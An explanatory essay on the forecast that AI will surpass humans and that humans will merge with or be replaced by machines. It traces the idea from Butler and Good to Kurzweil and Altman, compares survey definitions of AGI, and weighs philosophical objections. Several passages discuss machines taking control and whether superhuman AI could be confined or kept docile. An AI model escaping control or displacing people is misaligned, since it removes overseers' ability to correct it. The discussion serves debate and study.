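# Will AI surpass humans, and will humans merge with machines or be replaced by them? The arguments and the evidence

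## The claim, its three parts and where it came from

Writers on the technological singularity, and many transhumanists, predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform people at most tasks, and that humans will then either merge with the machines or be replaced by them. This prediction combines three claims that need quite different evidence. The singularity, in this usage, is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The prediction has roots in a newspaper letter of 1863, and the heads of large AI companies have repeated parts of it in recent years.

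The first part of the claim is that machines will surpass humans at most tasks. The second is that humans will merge with machines, so closely that a mind and a machine act as one thinker. Merging comes in degrees. Constant phone use is a weak form, a brain implant is a stronger one, and the most extreme is uploading, which means modelling a particular person's brain on a computer in enough detail to carry on that person's life. The third part is that machines will replace humans, which could mean replacing them as workers, as decision-makers or as a species. One kind of replacement could happen without another. For example, machines could do all the paid work in a country whose voters still write every law, or make every important decision without anyone dying.

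The three parts of the claim are less tightly linked than people usually suggest. In the usual account, machines surpass people, who must then merge with them or be replaced. But a patient can have a brain implant even if AI is mediocre, and a machine can replace the workers in one trade while being useless at every other. Only the broadest forms of replacement, the loss of nearly all work or of control over the future, depend heavily on machines being better than people at most things.

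AI could also surpass humans without merging with them or replacing them. Being better at most tasks doesn't determine who owns the machines, who may switch them off or whether anyone has electrodes in their head. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but the players haven't merged with the programs and still hold their own championships. Chess is a small and harmless case, and an economy may behave very differently, but even there surpassing would not logically imply merging or replacement.

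Merging and replacement overlap more than the "either/or" suggests. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the whole programme, argues in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species. If so, a complete merge would also replace the human species, though more gently.

### From Butler to Kurzweil

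The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) as a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than plants or animals, and wrote that people were "creating our own successors". He was at least half joking (he muses on courtship between steam engines). In the letter, machines replace humans as rulers of the earth "in the course of ages" but don't kill them. They keep humans in comfort, as humans keep horses and dogs, because they depend on people to build and repair them. Butler ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

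Alan Turing applied the idea to digital computers and expected machines to surpass humans sooner than earlier writers had. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) described how computers might learn and improve. He thought machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and expected machines to take control at some stage, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in the timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

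The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote Good often leave out this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010), the best-known academic treatment of the argument.

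Good's passage reads less like a prophecy of replacement with the condition restored. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Six years before, in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He judged it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did.

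Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, reprints his short piece in *Omni* magazine of January 1983, where he predicted "intelligences greater than our own" and compared what follows to the centre of a black hole. As a science-fiction writer, he also complained that realistic stories set more than a century ahead had become impossible unless the author put a nuclear war in between to slow things down. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge took him to mean technological progress in general, whereas Vinge's singularity had to be caused by a mind smarter than a human one.

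Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made all three claims in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that machines would match people in every essential function, then maintain and improve themselves without help, and that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was cheerful about this because he thought human minds could move into the machines. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) describes how a robot surgeon would model the brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a program, until the skull was empty and the mind ran on a computer. Leithauser suspected that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". Torres made a similar point nearly four decades later.

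Vinge (1993) returned to the subject at a NASA symposium with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought the third route, joining people to computers, was probably an easier way to reach the Singularity than AI alone, whereas later writers tend to treat merging as the way to survive AI. He had hoped that merging would also be safer but was no longer sure, because an enhanced human would still have an evolved taste for deadly competition.

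Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech and text recognition systems, added a timetable and made the merger the point of the process. He told Science Friday that in 1999, the year of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a computer would do anything a human can do by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity at 2045. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces that date to his projections of the price of computing. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the date and describes the merger as a link between brain and cloud that will "vastly expand our neocortices with layers of virtual neurons". The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who quotes that line in a review titled *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), found more speculation than science in the book. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for the merger of humans with AI, while Vinge meant the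 arrival of minds beyond human understanding, so people who argue about its date may be talking about different events.

### Transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human bodies and minds. Longer life, sharper memory, implants and uploading all fall under it. On their page for Moravec's *Mind Children*, Italian transhumanists credit the book with starting a new line of thought about AI, uploading and evolution after biology. Leithauser quotes Moravec's description of humans as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", which expresses the transhumanist attitude well. But transhumanism is a view about what is permissible and desirable, while the compound claim is a forecast, so someone can want implants and expect AI to stall, or expect the merger and dread it. Torres, for example, takes the prospect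 seriously and opposes it.

### Altman's two outcomes, and four more

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the claim its sharpest recent form in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He guessed that humanity can either "be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. Altman thought the merge had already begun, through phones, social media feeds and search engines, and that it might continue through electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot. Alex Hudson, a technologist, replied that December in *We're not in the merge* (2017). He doubted that a merge had begun, and pointed out that the idea assumes the machines will want to take people along.

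Altman offers only these two outcomes because he argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it is better to form one team. This assumes that superhuman AI will arrive, that nobody will stop it, that it will have wants of its own, and that dominance can't be shared. If any one of these assumptions is false, another outcome is possible.

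An AI with no ambitions of its own, or none that it can act on, could remain a tool under human authority, however capable it becomes. Good's condition about docility suggests this possibility. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines by rules or physical barriers, but Vinge rejected this as impractical. Altman has moved towards the idea of AI as a tool. Torres reports that on May 1, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

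Humans and machines might also coexist without merging. In Butler's version, humans are well fed but kept like domestic animals. Moravec offered a kinder picture in his next book, *Robot*. According to his summary in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, it suggests ways for humans to live comfortably in a fully automated economy. Machines replace humans as workers in that economy, but humans survive and nobody has to merge.

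Progress may stall, and Vinge described in 1993 how that would look. Single neurons would turn out to compute far more than most researchers assumed, which would mean the hardware of the day was perhaps ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Chip improvement would level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". He expected people to remember such a period as a golden age and as the end of progress. He took the possibility seriously enough to give a talk in 2007 called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which appears in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his work.

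Finally, people could halt the work on purpose, as Butler demanded. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this. He concludes only that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) will come "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of desire to go on, and active prevention. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Vinge had argued the same, on the grounds that a country that outlaws the technology merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Both were making a judgement about politics, which the nature of AI does not settle.

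### How developers make a present-day AI model

Butler was thinking of steam engines, and Good wrote before the microprocessor. The argument is now about large language models and related systems, and some of the later evidence makes sense only if the reader knows roughly how companies produce them.

A model of this kind is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network processes vast amounts of text, and often images and sound. At each point in a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these steps, the network can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires a fair amount of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Developers don't write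 these skills in by hand, so they find out what a finished model can do by testing it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Automatic checks take little effort to run and leave little room for dispute, so this stage is easiest to apply in programming and mathematics, and harder where quality is a matter of taste or takes years to show.

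Developers can then run the model as an agent. Software gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, carries out the actions it proposes, feeds back the results, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Many agents can work at once. The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), cites OpenAI's announcement on September 8, 2026 of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents. The model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent works. The agent can keep notes and consult them, but a lasting change to the model itself usually requires more training.

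### Who holds which part today

Kurzweil holds that machines will surpass humans and that humans will merge with them, and he welcomes both. Altman declared in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". He is also behind Merge Labs, which aims to compete with Elon Musk's brain-implant firm Neuralink, according to *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* in The Debrief. *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, recounts that Musk, too, has called humanity a bootloader. The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, expects AI to become better and cheaper than people at most tasks and to replace most of them as workers, but his forecast does not include extinction. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused his former employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence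 and risking human extinction.

Klainerman accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people on traditional measures of intelligence, but he doubts that they will soon invent new concepts, or keep improving themselves without human help.

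## What it means to surpass humans at most tasks

Whether AI has surpassed humans at most tasks depends on which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, which humans set the standard, and how reliable and cheap the AI has to be. People who use different criteria can agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it has surpassed humans.

### Four choices

A forecast about intellectual tasks alone is usually easier to fulfil than one that includes physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The respondents gave AI at least even odds of managing most of 39 listed tasks within ten years, but they put wiring a new home 17 years away. They put solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, even further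 away, at 27 years, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of those about three years after the survey.

How tasks are weighted matters just as much. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and fills a 40-hour week. AI does seven of the tasks better than the worker, but they are the quick ones, such as booking rooms and tidying spreadsheets, and together they take 12 hours. AI has then surpassed the worker at most tasks if each task counts equally, but not if tasks are weighted by time, because those seven fill only 30% of the working hours.

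Counting tasks is also easy to manipulate, because splitting "handle the correspondence" into five smaller tasks changes the count without changing the job. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them avoids this problem, but people stop spending time on a task once a machine takes it over. Current hours would therefore hide the machines' gains, so the hours should come from a fixed year. A third option is to weight tasks by their economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter does this when it describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with a human breadth of ability, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

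AI could be compared with an unskilled person, a typical worker, an expert or the best person alive. METR describes a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from "Emerging", for AI that matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", for AI that outperforms all skilled people. I. J. Good used the highest standard for his ultraintelligent machine, comparing it with "any man however clever".

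Organisations can do things that even the cleverest individual can't, such as designing and building an airliner. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies, markets and science as an institution fit the usual definitions of intelligence, although people rarely call them intelligent. AI systems can also work in groups. It is fairer to compare the 10,000 agents that reportedly worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with a research institute than with a single mathematician.

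Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has twenty steps, a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole. Its chance of finishing correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job about 36% of the time. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such jobs. The two would score almost equally well on a test of single steps. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the machine corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 60%.

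Whether AI has surpassed humans at a task can also depend on cost. If a system drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much, it has surpassed the lawyer in quality, though few clients would pay for it.

### The definitions in the surveys

AI Impacts uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines can do every task without human help "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both, AI Impacts asks survey respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

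An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Tom Adamczewski argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that researchers should therefore give the same date for both, but their answers are decades apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found that researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation much later than every task. In the 2023 survey, the dates by which researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance were about 70 years apart. The gap was still 56 years in the latest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

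Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some explanations. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Despite the instructions, they may consider what employers will adopt instead of what is feasible. The occupation question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious. Physical work probably isn't the whole explanation, because when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, their answers fell most often into the "computer and mathematical" category.

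The wording of the question can move an expert forecast by half a century, and readers mostly see only one of the resulting dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

Other surveys define this differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and compares machines with the median person paid to do each one. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work but is stricter about the work it covers. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, someone better than about nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation.

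| Definition | Tasks that count | Share required | Human standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | All tasks | Every task | "Human workers" | Lower than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | All occupations | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Lower than human workers |
| Human-level machine intelligence (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Economically relevant tasks | More than 90% | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Not stated |
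| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | At least 90% in every such occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Up to five times human labour |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter, in METR) | Economically valuable work | "Most" | "Humans" | Not stated |

These definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard. A system that outdid nine in ten professionals in every desk job, but cost three times their pay, could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and fail both of AI Impacts's. A cheap system that beat the median worker at every task, but not the top tenth of professionals, might meet both of AI Impacts's definitions and fail the Institute's, depending on which "human workers" AI Impacts has in mind. The Institute is also inconsistent about its own standard, which it describes in a footnote as "top human performance",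 a higher bar than the 90th percentile. None of the five definitions gives a success rate, which the twenty-step example suggests is a serious omission.

Some researchers think AGI already exists if it is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll was small and surveyed a different group from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but "a wide range" of tasks is an easier standard to meet than 90% of the tasks in every desk job.

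### Skill and the ability to learn

These definitions all measure what a machine can do, which Chollet thinks is the wrong way to measure intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure applies to a chosen range of tasks and allows for how far they differ from what the system has met before. Skill is only the product of this process, and developers can raise it as far as they like with enough training data or hand-coded knowledge.

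Chollet's example is a program that stores a vast table of situations, each paired with a suitable action, and looks up the closest match. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game while being useless at anything else. He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. People learn chess using abilities that also work elsewhere, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of those abilities, while a program's skill may be evidence only of its programmers' abilities.

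On this definition, AI could surpass humans at most tasks and still be less intelligent if it needed thousands of times more practice to learn each one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, calls efficient learning one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) raises a problem with a related ratio, the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it spends on learning. A system that has finished training gains nothing more, so its efficiency is zero, but it would be odd to conclude that it has no intelligence.

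Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, to test intelligence as he defines it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such puzzles may only measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose everyone agreed on what to measure. They would still have to decide how to put numbers on it, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this decision can change the apparent shape of progress. His example is the Elo rating used in chess. Underneath the ratings is a simpler model that gives each player a strength, *s*, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by constants to produce familiar-looking numbers:

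$$\text{Elo} = 400\log_{10}(s) + \text{constant}$$

If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly. But its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year and by ten every four years. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially or linearly means little unless the scale is specified.

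Changing the scale in this way doesn't affect who is ahead on a single task, because the stronger player has both the higher strength and the higher Elo rating, but it can change who is ahead on average. Suppose a machine scores 1 on one test and 100 on another, while a person scores 20 on both. The machine wins on average, by 50.5 to 20. If we take base-10 logarithms of the scores before averaging, the person wins by 1.3 to 1. This is a good reason to compare machines and people task by task before combining scores.

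Ord applies similar reasoning to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. He compares the time horizon to what engineers call the mean time between failures. In the simplest case, a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If that chance is 1%, the system has even odds of completing a 69-hour task. If it is 0.1%, the task can be about 690 hours long. Cutting the chance from 0.1% to zero makes the time horizon infinite, even though the error rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

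An infinite horizon on METR's widely used measure would therefore mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, which Ord describes as routine professional work on a computer. The system could still fall short of human intelligence in ways that matter, because the test doesn't cover the ability to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples, or come up with original ideas. Another system might also solve far harder computer problems with far less computing power.

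### Does "general intelligence" name anything?

Some people object that the comparison is confused because general intelligence is not a single quantity that machines could have more of. Much of their argument comes from Chollet. In the 1980s, two dozen prominent psychologists who were asked to define intelligence gave two dozen somewhat different answers. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single general factor, *g*. But Chollet notes that physical fitness would show the same pattern. Good runners tend to swim better than average, yet nobody concludes that the human body is suited to every physical task. Human minds are specialised too. People are very good at finding short routes between points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and they can barely handle shapes in four dimensions.

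The objection works against the view that all minds can be ranked on a single scale and that a machine will pass humans on it at a particular moment. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will surpass humans at most tasks, which requires only a list of tasks and a comparison on each. We can tell that a car is faster than a runner, or that a crane can lift more than a weightlifter, without a general theory of fitness. Chollet himself accepts performance as the right measure when all anyone wants from the system is that it do the task as specified.

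However, much work can't be fully specified in advance. A new employee has to learn unfamiliar software, handle unexpected customer requests, and adjust when the rules change. A machine that needs months of retraining each time hasn't matched that employee, even if it does last year's version of the job better. So Chollet's kind of intelligence, the ability to learn quickly, still matters to whether AI surpasses humans at most tasks, because many tasks require it.

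In this report, AI surpasses humans at a task when machines could do it without human help, better than the median person paid to do it, at least as reliably and at no greater cost. If the task keeps changing, the machines must also be able to learn the changes in time. AI surpasses humans at most tasks when the tasks that meet this standard make up more than half of the hours people worked in 2025, including physical work. Human-level machine intelligence is a higher bar because it requires AI to do every task, or nearly every task, as well as human workers.

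## Whether a machine could match every human mental ability

AI could surpass humans at most tasks even if no machine could match a few human abilities, but human-level machine intelligence allows far fewer exceptions. Since the 1960s, some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that certain human abilities are beyond any machine, and a few claim to have proved it. The best-known arguments against this view come from Chalmers, who published two in 2010, one about the brain and one about evolution. Both concern what people could build within centuries. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

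### The emulation argument

The argument from brain emulation has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. A heart is a machine in this sense, and biology gives little reason to treat the brain differently. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers thinks this will be possible because computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of those processes will reproduce any machine made of them. Nobody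 would need to understand how the brain produces thought. The emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The most direct way to deny that the brain is a machine is to accept Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is nonphysical and acts on the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. Although he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, he sees little evidence for a nonphysical mind whose effects on behaviour nobody could reproduce.

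The timing is easier to dispute. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered him in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the original article. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" weren't science.

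The argument also leaves out cost. An emulated accountant might do the work as well as a human but be too expensive to count as surpassing one.

### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can produce AI before long. Engineers have foresight and intelligence, which evolution started without, so they should be able to do it much faster.

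Researchers could try to do this by running an artificial version of evolution on a computer. The roboticist Alan Winfield describes this as a black-box approach, in which researchers set the initial conditions and leave the rest to a blind process, and he notes that it has already produced very simple AI. But Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on imitating evolution, since any method of design would do.

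The weak point is the step from "evolution produced intelligence" to "we can build it before long". Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet. Producing intelligence may also have taken extraordinary luck, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it was would live on one of those planets, so we can learn very little about the odds from the fact that it evolved here.

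Chalmers had two answers. First, if intelligence evolves easily, the universe should contain many more intelligent beings, and he is fairly sympathetic to the idea that our own existence is therefore evidence that it does. Second, octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, which observer selection can't explain as easily. Still, he took the problem seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest his case mainly on emulation. That seems right to me, because if intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, evolution would be a poor guide to how long intelligence takes to develop, though it would still show that ordinary matter can be intelligent.

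### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI, or may use legal, financial or military means to stop each other from building it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely.

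The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and thought this clause made it empty. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that without a proper account of defeaters the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". That would be fair if anything that stopped AI counted as a defeater, but the published definition is narrower. If nobody could ever emulate a brain, for example, the emulation argument would have a false premise, but that would not be a defeater. The distinction is not always clear, and Chalmers concedes that a lack of resources could count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

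Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, accepted the clause and argued that a defeater is probably coming. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds, most minds live in simulations. Prinz reasoned that if superintelligence is likely to arise, it has probably arisen already and we are probably living in one of its simulations. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built something that could threaten them.

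Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run with nobody watching. Superintelligent beings might run millions of universes at once and look only at the statistics, much as scientists now leave programs running overnight. They could probably also keep anything dangerous from leaking out of an unwatched simulation, so they would have little reason to shut ours down. Prinz also worried that disease, environmental destruction or weapons would wipe out humanity first. Chalmers granted that this might happen and returned to his conditional conclusion. Prinz's objections therefore address whether anyone will survive to build human-level AI, but not whether it can be built.

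### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that no machine can equal the human mind. Gödel had shown that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. The statement is roughly "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false, so rules that prove only true statements can't prove it, and it is therefore true. Lucas reasoned that a computer follows a fixed set of rules, while a human mathematician can step outside them and see that the statement is true, and so can do something the computer can't.

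The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She may have good grounds to think that a short list of axioms is consistent. But she would have no way to check a set of rules long enough to describe everything her brain does, and people contradict themselves often enough to make its consistency doubtful. She might then be in the same position as the machine.

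Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument further and concluded that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But Chalmers points out that Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanical system. If neurons can use such processes, engineers might build a device that uses them too. So even if Penrose is right, his argument rules out human-level AI only on ordinary computers. The same answer applies to Pigliucci, who suspects that human intelligence isn't algorithmic but attributes it to the activity of a physical brain.

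In a related argument, Selmer Bringsjord claims that humans can compute things no ordinary computer can, and that an ordinary computer can never create a system with this ability. Chalmers doubts that humans have it. He adds that if nature contains processes beyond ordinary computation, a computer that can act on the physical world might direct the assembly of a machine that uses them.

Computer scientists gave this style of argument a new form in 2025. On their formal definitions, an AI system that is accurate, and that people trust to be accurate, can't also be a human-level reasoner, because a person can easily and provably solve some problems that the system can't. Their argument, which resembles Gödel's, uses a question about the system itself that the system can't answer without being wrong. An accurate system therefore has to give no answer. A person who trusts the system to be accurate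 knows this, and can work out the answer from it.

This is a conflict between three properties, and a machine could avoid it by making mistakes, as human reasoners do. The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since a machine can fail it on a handful of contrived problems unlike the work in anyone's job. In 2026 another researcher derived a barrier for self-modifying systems from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. The theorem limits what people can guarantee about programs in general, not how well a particular program can perform.

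### Skill and background understanding

In a 1972 book, Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day, which tried to write down knowledge as facts and rules. He argued that people mostly don't think that way. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowd relies on a trained body and a feel for what people in a restaurant are likely to do, rather than on rules, and he would struggle to put most of what he knows into words. If a programmer tried to write it all out as rules, each rule would need further rules about when it applied.

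Dreyfus's objection applies to machines that follow symbolic rules. Because it concerns behaviour, it would rule out human-level AI if it applied to every kind of machine. But as Chalmers notes, someone who denies that the brain follows symbolic rules can still accept that it works mechanically at a lower level, as networks of simple connected units do. Today's large language models are such networks, and their success partly vindicates Dreyfus, who was right that hand-written rules were a poor way to produce ordinary competence.

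Later critics have kept the argument about bodies. In commentaries on Chalmers's article, Francis Heylighen stressed that human intelligence depends on having a body, and Chris Nunn stressed the role of culture. Chalmers answered that engineers can supply both, by giving AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain together with its surroundings. He accepts that this may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Those extra resources could make up most of what a machine needs to do a waiter's job, but that is a practical difficulty.

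### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 objection is about understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an enormous rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the instructions and passes out other characters. The answers read like a native speaker's, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer programmed with the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it too would only be shuffling symbols.

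A common reply is that the person is only a component, and that the whole system of person, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand a word. Chalmers argues that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, not just its outputs, would also duplicate understanding and consciousness. Philosophers still disagree, and it isn't clear that any experiment could settle the question, because the room is designed to give answers as good as a native speaker's.

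Searle assumes that the room gets the answers right and asks what is missing, so his thought experiment doesn't challenge the claim about performance. Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, much like Chollet's imaginary game-playing program. If Searle and Block are right, a machine could match every human answer and still have no mind. A program that diagnosed illness as well as a doctor could still take over the doctor's diagnostic work, even if it understood nothing about illness.

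Searle's argument does not support the prediction that a machine without understanding would eventually reveal that lack by making strange mistakes. The prediction may be true of particular systems, and people can test it.

Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence through outputs. In a 2019 interview quoted by Commonweal, he likewise said that intelligence is a matter of "what they can do, what outputs they can produce given their inputs". This leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to merge with one. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from the same work, Chalmers writes that people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. If Searle is right, the result may be a machine that talks like them but experiences nothing.

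### Complex systems

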